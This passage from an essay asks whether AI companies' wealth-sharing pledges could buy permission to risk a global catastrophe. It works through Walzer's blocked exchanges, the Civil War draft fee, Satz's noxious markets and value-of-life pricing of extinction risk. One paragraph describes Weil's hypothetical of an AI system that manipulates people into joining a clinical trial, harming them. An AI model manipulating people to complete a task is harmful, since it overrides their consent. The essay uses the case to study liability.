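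Economists ignore this difference when they ask only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers. Heutel and Kelleher know of no moral philosopher who has accepted that test, because a policy can pass it by making the richest people richer at the expense of the poorest. They criticise the climate economist William Nordhaus on similar grounds. His "optimal" policy comes from a model in which everyone ends up better off after certain transfers of money, but he recommends only the cuts in emissions. Without the transfers, some people could end up worse off.

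An AI company that says its technology will create more than enough wealth for everyone is also talking about compensation that could happen. A pledge deserves some credit for making a small part of that compensation real.

Someone who thinks permission comes before payment can accept the dam example. They can say that the city should judge the dam and the $5 million together as one plan, which it can do before any money changes hands. This is a sensible reply, but it concedes that payment can be one of the facts that make an act permissible. The view still rules out building the dam without a justification and then acquiring one by paying. The city also has to be bound to pay. If it is free to reduce the $5 million later or spend it on a concert hall, the farmers shouldn't treat the money as part of the plan.

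Including the payment in the plan also can't justify a project that does more harm than good. If the dam still brought the city $10 million but ruined farms worth $12 million, fully compensating the farmers would leave the city $2 million worse off than if it had never built the dam. Similarly, sharing an AI company's profits affects how people divide the gains if the technology works, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

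In *Carbon Offsetting*, Dan Baras rejects two assumptions in the parallel argument about carbon: that emitting and then offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and that only the net result matters. The second is the one to question here, because a large enough payment could improve the net result of almost anything. The most effective malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, the $75 billion of shares that Anthropic plans to set aside would save 15 million people, more than the 8.2 million expected deaths in the earlier example. No charity could spend so much at that rate, but the figures are close enough that someone might be tempted to think the payment justifies the risk.

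Suppose a gambler offers a man $1 million to put a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet to a sleeping stranger's head and pull the trigger once. The man plans to give all the money to malaria charities, which would save about 200 people. The expected harm is a sixth of a death, so the benefits exceed it by about 1,200 to one, far beyond the margin Saunders suggests. Saunders doesn't have to approve, because he treats net benefit as necessary for a risky act to be permissible and doesn't claim that it is always sufficient. Most people would say that the man may not pull the trigger. The stranger has not agreed to the risk, and saving 200 people elsewhere does not give the man the right to impose it.

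## The view that some permissions should not be for sale

On the third view, some permissions should not be for sale, even if the seller is willing. Suppose the stranger in the revolver example wakes up in time, hears the odds, and agrees to the shot for $1 million, which he wants for his children. The man with the gun has now paid for the stranger's permission, but many people would still want the law to stop him, and in most countries he would be guilty of a serious crime if the gun went off.

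The best-known version of this view comes from the American political theorist Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer argued that a society distributes jobs, schooling, punishment, honours and political power as well as money, and that each of these goods should be distributed according to what it means to the people distributing it. People who know what literary prizes and medicine are for will want the prizes to go to good writers and the medicine to the sick. As Reiner (2025) explains in *Walzer and Justice*, Walzer therefore had no single principle of fairness that applied to everything.

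Walzer objected when people could use one good to get unrelated ones. A film star may own three yachts, but her money shouldn't get her a shorter prison sentence or make her brother a judge. Walzer did not mind if one person had much more money than another. Even if a society gave everyone the same amount, their choices would soon make the amounts unequal again. He called each area of life with its own rule of distribution a sphere. He thought that if money stayed in its sphere, people with little of it could still do well in others, and the rich couldn't dominate everyone else.

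### Blocked exchanges

Money is hard to keep in its sphere because people will trade almost anything for it. Walzer's chapter on money and commodities begins with Marx's description of money as the "universal pander", which couples people with goods they should not have. Walzer responds with a list of 14 blocked exchanges, trades that a society forbids because money should not buy what is being traded. The table groups them by subject.

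| Subject | What money should not buy |
| --- | --- |
| People and families | Human beings; rights to marry and have children |
| Public power | Votes and officials' decisions; criminal justice; public office |
| Basic freedoms | Freedom of speech, press, religion and assembly; the right to leave the country |
| Shared duties | Exemption from military service, jury duty and other work the community imposes |
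| Basic protection | Police protection and schooling, except as extras; "desperate exchanges" |
| Recognition and affection | Prizes and honours; divine grace; love and friendship |
| Crime | Killings, blackmail, stolen goods and other criminal sales |

Love is on the list because it can't be bought. Someone who pays for a vote may well get it, so the law has to forbid the sale. Permissions to endanger people are like votes in this respect, because a government could certainly sell them.

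Walzer gave most of these exchanges only a few sentences. In *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a summary of the chapter, a blogger concedes that Walzer is sometimes too sketchy but thinks this is hard to avoid in a book that covers so many societies. Two of the entries, exemption from military service and desperate exchanges, directly concern danger.

### The $300 exemption

Congress passed the first national draft law in March 1863, during the American Civil War. According to American Heritage's *1863 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago*, the law covered men between 20 and 45, but a draftee could avoid serving by hiring a substitute or paying the government $300. The fee was close to a year's wages for an unskilled labourer.

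This was a purchased permission by the four tests. Congress had the power to excuse a man from the draft, and he paid to be excused. He then had no further duty under that draft, and he could pay again if he was picked in a later one. Walzer objected that Congress should never have put the exemption up for sale.

Congress meant the fee to help poorer men, since hiring a substitute could cost a draftee as much as $1,500. Some cities and counties paid the fee for their residents, and insurance societies covered it for a monthly premium. The fee was still more unpopular than substitution, perhaps because it seemed to put a price on a man's life. In July 1863 the draft set off several days of riots in New York that killed more than 100 people. In his 1998 Tanner Lectures, Sandel says Congress introduced the fee to calm these protests, but the March law already included it.

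The drafts supplied few soldiers directly. Levine (1981), in *Draft Evasion in the North during the Civil War, 1863-1865*, reports that only 46,347 (6 per cent) of the 776,829 men called in four drafts had to serve. Many of the others never reported or had a medical excuse. The historian James McPherson estimates that about 87,000 men paid the fee, which would have raised $26 million.

Walzer thought the fee turned a duty that citizens owed one another, in a war for the republic's survival, into a private transaction. When a man paid it, the army still needed a soldier, so the danger passed to someone who couldn't raise $300 or who needed the money a substitute could earn.

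Walzer did not compare the draft with AI, and the comparison only partly fits. A draftee paid to escape a danger that his neighbours still faced, while an AI developer that bought permission to build a dangerous system would be paying to endanger everyone, including itself. But in both cases, a payment would settle a question that citizens might reasonably expect to decide together.

### Desperate exchanges

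A desperate exchange, or "trade of last resort", is one that a person accepts only because the alternatives are so bad. Walzer cites the eight-hour day, the minimum wage, and health and safety regulations as rules against such trades. A roofer may not offer to work without a harness for an extra $5 an hour, however much he wants the money.

This rule also protects other roofers, though it may seem to insult the judgment of the one who wants to work without a harness. If he could give it up, employers would prefer him, and the others might have to make the same offer to keep their jobs. Debra Satz makes a similar point about child labour in *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010). It may make sense for one poor family to send a child to work, but when many do so, adult wages fall and hardly any poor family can afford to keep its children at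 school. A legal ban on child labour can therefore give poor families a choice they would not otherwise have.

Walzer admitted that people will always disagree about what counts as desperation. Even some defenders of free markets accept that desperation can make a deal unfair. *Just Market Exchanges*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, describes a man dying of thirst in the desert who promises all his property for some water. The common law would not make him keep the promise. The essay also discusses a desperate woman who sells a kidney, and concludes that the buyer should pay what he would have paid if she had not been desperate. The essay's remedy is a fairer price, while Walzer's is to forbid the sale. A fairer price is enough for the man in the desert, who needs the water, but it does less for the roofers, who would still be working without harnesses.

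An AI developer could create a desperate exchange if its systems put people out of work and it then offered them a monthly income for dropping their objections to its next model. They would agree partly out of a need the developer had helped create. The current pledges include no condition like this.

### Sandel's two objections

Walzer's list is less clear about why these sales are wrong. Sandel gives two reasons in his lectures. The first, which he calls coercion, is that people may sell something because they have no decent alternative, as when a peasant sells a kidney to feed his starving family. In his 2012 book, he describes this objection in terms of inequality and fairness. The second, corruption, is that selling something can degrade it. In an extract from the book on the website Farnam Street, Sandel writes that when we allow a sale, we implicitly accept treating the thing as a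 commodity, an instrument of profit and use.

One way to tell the objections apart is to imagine a kidney sale in a society where everyone is comfortably off and well informed. If the sale no longer seems wrong, the problem was unfairness, but if it still seems wrong, the objection is to treating the human body as merchandise.

Sandel applies both objections to the modern American army, which hires volunteers instead of drafting people. Thirty per cent of the army troops sent to the Gulf War were Black, nearly three times the Black share of the population, so he suspects that many soldiers enlisted because they had few other options. Better jobs elsewhere would answer that objection, but not his other one, that defending the country is a citizen's duty and that treating it as just another job degrades it. He asks why, if it is only a job, the country should not hire foreigners or a company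 of mercenaries.

This argument is more convincing for the draftee who pays $300 than for the soldier who takes a wage. Firefighters are paid too, and few people think the pay degrades what they do. The draftee, however, used money to get out of a duty he admitted he had.

The closest example to a benefit-sharing pledge in Sandel's lectures is a 1995 ballot measure in Washington State to allow more gambling. Casino promoters said that if it passed, they would share 10 per cent of the profits among the people who had voted in the election. Defenders of the measure argued that state governments often take a share of casino profits and that this plan simply paid voters directly, but voters rejected it.

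Sandel compares the offer with a politician's promise of a $500 tax cut, and he can't find a good reason to call one a bribe and the other respectable. He concludes that both treat voters as customers, when voters should be deciding together what is good for the community. He is probably too hard on the tax cut, because people who vote for lower taxes are voting on how much tax they should pay. Voters in Washington were deciding whether gambling would be good for the state, and the payment gave them a reason to vote for it whether or not they thought it would be.

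The same distinction applies to payments from AI companies, although Sandel wasn't writing about them. A dividend is like the tax cut if citizens vote on how to share the wealth that AI creates, because the dividend is what they are voting on. It is like the casino money if they get it only by approving a system that could kill them.

Sandel objected to tradable pollution rights mainly on grounds of corruption. He feared that permits would remove the stigma from polluting, and that if rich countries could buy their way out of cutting emissions, others would stop seeing the effort as a shared sacrifice. He later conceded that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, but he kept both worries about a global market. He also revised his example of the Grand Canyon hiker, who now throws his can into the canyon and pays someone to pick up litter in the Himalayas. Sandel admits that the comparison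 is imperfect, because cleaning up the Himalayas does nothing for the canyon, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx (2016), in *Emissions Trading Ethics*, have some sympathy for such objections but think good design can meet them. They would count emissions where companies produce them instead of where consumers do, and make companies buy their allowances at auction, perhaps with a tax that rises as a company buys more. Design matters even more for pollutants that stay near their source. An American programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits, begun in the 1990s to reduce acid rain, succeeded overall, but the Center for Progressive Reform warns that unrestricted trading can create "hot spots" of hazardous pollution, including in poor communities.

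Sandel's concession about carbon dioxide does little to support selling permission to risk a global catastrophe, because breathing emits carbon dioxide but doesn't create a chance of human extinction.

### Satz's four marks of a noxious market

Satz judges a market by what it does to the people in it, and in particular by whether they can deal with one another as equals, without begging or pushing each other around. She rejects the idea that the main trouble with these sales is that they corrupt the thing sold. She gives four marks of what she calls noxious markets, and a market can become noxious by scoring high on one or several of them.

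One of her examples is a memo that the economist Lawrence Summers wrote while working at the World Bank. In it, he argued that rich countries should pay poor ones to take their toxic waste, an exchange that would supposedly benefit both.

| Mark | Meaning | The trade in toxic waste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak agency | People don't know what they are agreeing to, or others agree for them | Corrupt governments may take the money while their poorest citizens get the waste |
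| Vulnerability | One side is much more desperate or needy than the other | Poor countries might refuse, or hold out for better terms, if they were richer |
| Extreme harm to individuals | The market leaves people without a minimum of well-being or control over their lives | Many people might fall ill or die, some of them in later generations |
| Extreme harm to society | The market damages the conditions people need to live as equals | Satz finds this hard to show directly |

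Satz's chapter does not discuss AI, but its argument could be applied to a hypothetical market in which governments or individuals sell AI developers permission to create a risk of global catastrophe. She might not accept this application.

Weak agency fits such a market best. The sellers wouldn't know how large a risk they were accepting, because experts disagree widely about it. Children and people not yet born would also be at risk, and others would have to agree for them. Satz's usual remedy for weak agency is better information, which would help voters and regulators but can't give people not yet born a say.

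Whether vulnerability applies depends on who is selling the permission. Dividing Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value among everyone alive gave about $183 each. That is two months' income for someone who lives on $3 a day, who might accept an offer that a wealthy person would reject. But a rich country's government negotiating for its citizens would hardly be desperate, and it could refuse or demand much more.

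The mark of extreme harm to individuals does not clearly fit a small chance of death, because Satz is thinking of outcomes such as famine. Loggers in the United States face a risk of death of roughly one in 1,000 every year, and hardly anyone wants to abolish paid logging. Satz offers no figure for how likely an extreme harm must be before this mark applies. When the risk is small, the number of people who would die together matters more than the danger to any one of them.

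Satz's clearest case of extreme harm to society is a market in votes, which would give the rich more than their share of power over everyone else even if they used it well. This is a different harm from extinction. If a company could buy the decision about whether everyone must live with a risk, it would have bought something very like a law, so the mark of extreme harm to society would apply even if the disaster never happened. It would not apply if a legislature had already decided on the evidence that the system was safe enough and then charged the developer for a licence.

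Satz also imagines that passengers on the *Titanic* could buy cheaper tickets without a place in a lifeboat. Even if everyone could afford the better ticket, she would worry that employers might make their staff travel on the cheaper one. She also cites the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's point that a captain who knew he had a place in a lifeboat might steer a riskier course. Wolff supports this with evidence that when drivers had to wear seat belts but passengers did not, more passengers died at first, because drivers who felt safer took more risks.

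Human extinction would kill an AI company's executives too, so they have the same reason to be careful as a captain who would go down with his ship. But they may not believe the danger is real. Wolff's point applies more strongly to lesser disasters, such as mass unemployment, from which their wealth would protect them.

Satz stresses that noxious markets should not always be banned. Heroin markets survive bans, and sometimes a safety net or better information does more good than a prohibition. She argues most firmly for blocking markets that undermine people's equal standing, as a market in votes would. If she is right, the strongest reason not to sell permissions to endanger everyone is that the buyer, even one who pays generously, would take a decision away from other people.

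### Three different claims

"This should not be for sale" can mean several things. In *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, Agmon (2024) criticises philosophers for treating "markets", "selling" and "putting a price tag on" things as the same. He distinguishes between transferring something at all, selling it, trading it in an organised market, and handing public services to private owners. Someone who thinks people must not transfer their votes objects to giving a vote away as well as to selling one, while someone who objects only to selling kidneys may welcome their donation.

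People who object to selling a permission may likewise be making any of the three claims in this table. The AI examples are illustrations and don't come from Agmon.

| Claim | In the Civil War draft | In AI development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The permission should not exist | Nobody may stay at home | Nobody may build a system that could cause a global catastrophe |
| It may exist, but money should not buy it | A man who is too ill to fight may stay at home | A regulator may license a system that it finds safe enough |
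| Money may buy it, but only within limits | Only religious objectors may pay $300 | Developers may bid for shares of a fixed total risk |

The Union draft in the Civil War exempted men for illness from the start. In July 1864 Congress abolished the $300 exemption for most men but kept it for religious objectors, whose money went to sick and wounded soldiers. Paying to stay home was much more objectionable when a man had no better reason for not serving, such as illness or religious belief.

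If nobody should have the permission at all, the price doesn't matter. Countries that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, may not develop such weapons, and no fee would change that. The claim that nobody should have the permission is the strongest of the claims, and it needs an argument about the danger itself, such as Saunders's demand for overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Arguments against selling things can't show that nobody should have them. Most of Walzer's blocked exchanges forbid only the sale of things that people can still have in other ways, such as votes, public offices and exemptions from jury duty.

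His argument therefore points to the second claim. Drug regulation already works this way. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States usually pays the regulator more than $4 million to review its application, but neither that fee nor a larger one would buy approval. If regulators licensed AI systems the same way, they should ignore a company's benefit-sharing pledge when deciding whether to approve its system.

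Under the third claim, money could play a bigger part once a government had fixed the total danger. The acid rain programme capped power plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions before companies traded their allowances. An AI version might allow all developers together to create, say, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, and auction shares of it. A rich company could then buy a larger share but couldn't raise the total. The scheme would need a trusted way to measure each developer's risk. It would also need a defence of the one-in-a-million figure, which the auction couldn't provide.

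### Whether money changes what things mean

In *Money and Complex Equality*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1995) disputes the first step of Walzer's argument. He argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects the meaning of other goods and is wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people can exchange them for money. Waldron agrees that some sales are wrong but gives a different explanation. He also thinks people should question the meanings they have inherited instead of simply applying them.

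Some religious practices involve payment without losing their meaning. Reason's *Markets vs. Morals?* mentions synagogues that sell seats for the High Holy Days, cathedrals that put a price on candles, and Polish weddings where guests pin banknotes to the bride's dress in exchange for a dance. The guests don't see this as hiring her to dance. Brennan writes on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) that he and Jaworski regard the meaning of money as a social construct that could have been different.

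These examples seriously weaken the idea that putting a price on something always degrades it. They do much less to defend the $300 exemption. A worshipper who buys a candle leaves the next one no worse off, but when a man bought his way out of the Union army, someone else had to go. One can object to that without any theory about the meaning of money. Waldron's criticism therefore gives people who want to block some sales a reason to prefer Satz's grounds to Walzer's.

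A related objection is that meanings differ between places and change over time. Satz notes that life insurance once horrified people. In 1863 Congress considered it acceptable to sell exemptions from the draft, but when it drafted men again in 1917 it banned substitutes and payments. If a society's shared meanings decide what money may buy, it is hard to see how anyone could have criticised the exemption fee in 1863, except by saying that most Americans already rejected it.

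Sandel recognises this difficulty. If the right way to treat something depends on current opinion, critics have no argument once opinion changes. If it depends on the thing's true nature, they have to prove what that nature is. Sandel tries to avoid both problems by arguing from comparisons with other cases. Walzer's answer, as Reiner describes it, is that a critic can appeal to people's deeper beliefs and show that their practices don't live up to them. A critic in 1863 could have said that a republic which asks citizens to die for it can't excuse those who pay $300. Steven Lukes asks in the title of his chapter in *Walzer and Justice* whether people in a divided country still share enough for such an appeal to work.

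Walzer's approach is hard to apply to AI because the technology is too new for permission to build a dangerous system to have any settled meaning, and because the people at risk don't belong to one society. Sandel's method works better, but its answer depends heavily on which comparison people choose. A government can reasonably sell the permission within limits if it is like a pollution permit, but nobody should sell it if it is like a vote.

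### Permissions that societies already sell

Governments already sell permits to pollute the air, even though pollution kills people. Employers pay divers and miners more because the work might kill them. A defender of selling AI permissions can reasonably ask how the danger from AI is different, and the question has several possible answers.

One objection to selling permission to risk a catastrophe is that the harm would be irreversible. Every death is irreversible, including a miner's, so the more useful distinction is whether a society survives to correct its mistake. If the pollution allowed under sulphur permits kills more people than expected, the government can issue fewer permits, but nobody could tighten the rules after human extinction. Carbon dioxide lies somewhere in between, since some of its effects will last for thousands of years, and governments sell permits for it anyway.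 Irreversibility is therefore a reason for much stricter limits, but it counts less against selling permission for an AI risk that people could recover from.

Another answer is that people can't leave the planet to escape the risk. A miner who decides that the pay isn't worth the danger can look for another job, though he may not find one easily. The economist Albert Hirschman, whom Satz discusses, distinguished "exit", leaving a bad arrangement, from "voice", trying to change it. When exit is impossible, people have only voice, and a company that could buy permission from a few of them would take that away from everyone else. This is a good reason to keep the decision out of the market, but it doesn't determine what the decision should be. For example, people can't exit from the climate, but they might still vote to allow some emissions.

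The number of people exposed is, on its own, the weakest of these answers. A one-in-a-billion risk to everyone alive means about eight expected deaths, far fewer than ordinary driving causes in a day. Numbers matter most when the same event would kill everybody, because no one would be left to help, whereas after a mine disaster other people can rescue the survivors and look after the families.

American rules for commercial rocket launches allow companies to impose some risk on people who never agreed to it, without selling that permission. A launch may create no more than a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury for any member of the public. Across the public as a whole, the expected harm may be no more than an average of one casualty per 10,000 such launches. A company that can't meet these limits can redesign the rocket or move its flight path away from towns, but it can't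 pay the government for a higher limit.

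## Whether a price for catastrophic risk can be set and paid

On the compensation view, a rocket company could buy a higher launch limit by fully compensating the people it endangered, and an AI developer could do the same. This requires working out how much compensation is enough. Governments already put a price on small risks, and their method also gives a price for a global catastrophe, though a very uncertain one.

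### The basic sum

The method uses the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, though none of them has agreed to die for that amount. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies use values of about $10 million or more.

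The price of a risk is then

*chance of the catastrophe* × *number of people exposed* × *value of a statistical life*.

The risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone falls on 8.2 billion people. Most of them are much poorer than Americans and could pay less for the same safety, so the table also uses a value of $1 million per life.

| Chance of killing everyone | Price at $1 million a life | Price at $10 million a life | Price per person |
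| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | $8.2 billion | $82 billion | $1 to $10 |
| One in 1,000 | $8.2 trillion | $82 trillion | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 1% | $82 trillion | $820 trillion | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 10% | $820 trillion | $8,200 trillion | $100,000 to $1 million |

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so a developer that imposed a 1 per cent risk would owe about eight months of world output at the lower value and seven years of it at the higher one.

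The formula has no term for people who would have been born later, for anything people value besides their own survival, or for benefits. If the same AI system would cure diseases, the developer could fairly ask to subtract the lives it expected to save. Choosing the value of a life is also awkward. If the value varied with each country's income, endangering poor people would cost less, as in Summers's memo about toxic waste, but a uniform $1 million is far below what Americans demand for themselves.

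### What the pledges would cover

The same calculation can also start with a payment and give the risk it could cover. If everyone alive shared the $42.6 billion stake that OpenAI's chief executive suggested giving the US government, each person would get about $5. At $1 million a life, that pays for a risk of death of about five in a million.

| Payment | Total | Per person | Risk covered at $1 million a life | Risk covered at $10 million a life |
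| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of OpenAI (July 2026) | $43 billion | $5 | 5 in a million | 0.5 in a million |
| Anthropic's fund (20 November 2026) | $75 billion | $9 | 9 in a million | 0.9 in a million |
| All the Anthropic shares meant for public purposes | $300 billion | $37 | 37 in a million | 4 in a million |
| The whole of Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | $183 | 183 in a million | 18 in a million |

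People who run AI companies have estimated much larger risks. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of AI going "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

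If a life is valued at $1 million, compensating people for a 10 per cent risk of death would cost $100,000 per person. Anthropic's fund comes to $9 per person, which would be enough only if a life were valued at about $90.

This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because no single company creates the whole risk. But if Anthropic were one of ten developers equally responsible for a 10 per cent risk, giving away every share in the company would cover only about a fiftieth of the price of its one percentage point.

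### Scott Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander got a much smaller figure in his reply to Soares, who wants developers to pay in advance for endangering everyone. Alexander used an estimate by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, who put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38 per cent. He valued the world at 20 times its annual output of $100 trillion, or $2,000 trillion. A 0.38 per cent risk of losing it therefore costs $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year for 77 years.

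For comparison, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $67 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The AI industry might conceivably pay $100 billion, at least once it earned more. But Alexander called his figure a vast underestimate because it ignores the value of human life. Adding $1 million for each life, with the same forecast and the same 77 payments, would bring it to about $400 billion a year, before counting any lost output.

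He was uneasy about the method even at the lower figure. On his assumptions, anyone whose actions had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. He couldn't tell whether this was absurd or he just had poor intuitions about such small numbers.

He also found a loophole in Soares's suggestion that a developer might pay partly with a share of the value its technology captures. Suppose OpenAI says that if it builds superintelligence, it will keep 10 per cent of the universe and leave the rest to humanity. It then offers to cover its insurance bill by keeping only 9 per cent. One per cent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so on paper OpenAI has overpaid, but it has spent nothing and the world is just as dangerous as before.

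Closing the loophole also has a drawback. Alexander pointed out that requiring a developer to pay with money it already has could block a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a utopia. Soares agreed that the scheme was underspecified and said he had never meant it as a policy proposal.

A requirement to pay now seems the better of the two rules. A developer can make a promise about the universe without spending anything, and nobody could enforce it against a company that had just built a superintelligence. The chance of utopia would still be a reason to allow the project, but people should weigh it directly instead of counting it as a payment.

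### Why the price rises faster than the risk

The basic calculation sets the price of a 10 per cent risk of death at 10,000 times that of a one-in-100,000 risk. Someone who would accept $100 for the smaller risk should therefore accept $1 million for the larger one. Many people wouldn't, because money is worth less to people the more of it they have, and they can't spend any of it if they die.

The effect can be worked out from a standard economic model that Jones (2023) applies to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the model, γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their well-being however rich they are. Jones sets the well-being of an average American at 6 units a year, and when γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise it above a ceiling of 7.

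Suppose this American may run a single risk of death, *p*, in return for permanently higher consumption *c*, measured as a multiple of what she consumes today. She is no worse off if

(1 − *p*) × (7 − 1/*c*) ≥ 6.

| One-time risk of death | Rise in consumption by the basic sum | Rise she actually needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 200% |
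| 15% | 90% | No rise is enough |

The basic sum is accurate for small risks but far too low for a 10 per cent risk. Above one in seven, or about 14 per cent, no amount of money would fully compensate someone for the risk, and Musk's higher figure is above that limit. A richer payer would not help, because the limit comes from how much money can do for the recipient.

Small-risk values may also be unreliable when everyone might die together. Economists estimate them partly from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, and a miner may take such a job to earn money for his children. He would not have that reason if the same disaster would kill them too. Jones's models do not account for this difference. He notes that they treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people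 think extinction is worse, and he accepts that their view could justify more caution than his results suggest.

### How much danger growth could be worth

Jones mainly asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Suppose AI raises growth in consumption to 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States over the past 150 years, and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running AI for another year is therefore 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, and the gain is 10 per cent.

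In Jones's model, people should use AI at first, even if it carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times as much. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1, they should stop after 40 years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 per cent higher and a total risk of 4 per cent. But if the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, because the expected loss in the first year is worth 12 per cent of consumption and the gain is only 10 per cent. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures for illustration.

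In a second model, people face the whole risk when they adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for different benefits. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
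| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly more attractive than fast growth, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Longer life avoids this limit, since people who live twice as long get twice as many years of well-being. So the risks that Amodei and Musk have named are too high to accept for money alone, unless γ is close to 1, but most of them could be worth accepting for much longer lives. If anything could compensate for a risk that large, it would probably be extra years of life, which a developer can't provide in advance.

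The last column needs some caution because Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so part of the benefit comes from a larger future population. When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, but hardly anyone alive today would agree to a nine-in-ten chance of death. The models also assume that everyone shares in the growth, and a person whose income stayed the same would have no reason to accept even the 1.9 per cent risk.

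In these models, poorer people gain more from growth, so they should be willing to take larger risks than rich people. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that AI entrepreneurs may also tolerate more risk than the average person.

### The price of making AI safer

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build AI and considers how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. People can spread the cost over several years, but the spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk.

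In Jones's main case, a 1 per cent risk lies ten years away. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of output, though in a third of the runs it was nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. According to his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), Jones now puts the right figure at 1 per cent of American output or more, which is over $310 billion a year. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that even with a risk of about 1 per cent, society should give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid it.

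These sums would pay for prevention but would not remove all of the risk. In Jones's main case, a decade of very heavy spending cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, a developer that had to compensate people for the remaining risk would owe each American $67,000.

### Damages for a near miss

Several proposals would make developers pay before a catastrophe without first working out the full price. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes starting with the smaller accidents that AI causes before then.

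Weil points out that courts in negligence cases ask narrow questions about care, such as whether a driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he should have been driving such a large car. A developer that followed standard safety practice would probably owe nothing, even if that practice was inadequate. Weil therefore wants courts to hold developers strictly liable, however careful they were, as courts already do with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

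That rule doesn't work when the harm is too large for any company to pay for. Once damages would bankrupt a developer, it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster kills one million people or ten million. Weil proposes punitive damages after a near miss. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers and manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company responsible would pay for their injuries, plus a sum for the much larger disaster that a more capable system with the same fault might have caused.

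The rule works only if near misses are common. Weil explains that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they could cover only ten times that loss. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion for each incident. At $1 million a life, human extinction would be an $8,200 trillion loss, so near misses would have to be 82,000 times as likely as extinction. A disaster that killed a million people would be a $1 trillion loss, so near misses would have to be only ten times as likely as the disaster.

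Courts award punitive damages to punish, but Weil's version would work more like a price, since it would rise with the risk and apply even to a careful developer. The patients in the drug trial would normally receive the money, though, and everyone else who faced the larger danger would get nothing. Insurance would also be a problem, because states such as New York refuse to enforce cover for punitive damages. Weil accepts that courts would need better ways to estimate the risk, and that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with drugs.

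### Fines that insurers would have to pay

The website Extinction Bounties proposes fines that match the expected harm, with the money going to whoever exposes the violation first. Under this system, another walker at the Grand Canyon who filmed the hiker throwing his cans away could collect the hiker's $100 fine. AI developers would have to carry insurance against the fines, so insurers would audit them and raise premiums for any that looked reckless. Labs would also find it hard to hide violations, because any employee could become rich by revealing one.

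The best part of the idea is its incentives for inspection, which Soares's scheme lacked, and its main weakness is the size of the fines. The website suggests that all the money in the world might be a lenient fine for risking human extinction. No insurer could pay that, so none could honestly sell the cover, and a developer that must have insurance would have to stop. The scheme would then be a ban with rewards for informers. That may be what its supporters want, but a ban needs a clear rule. The website would leave the definition of forbidden AI "a little fuzzy", which would also prevent insurers from pricing the fines.

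### A deposit before deployment

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why developers might race even if they expected to lose by it. Suppose two developers are close to deploying a very powerful AI. It costs $100 billion to deploy and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deployed first gets $1 trillion and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, each loses $10 trillion.

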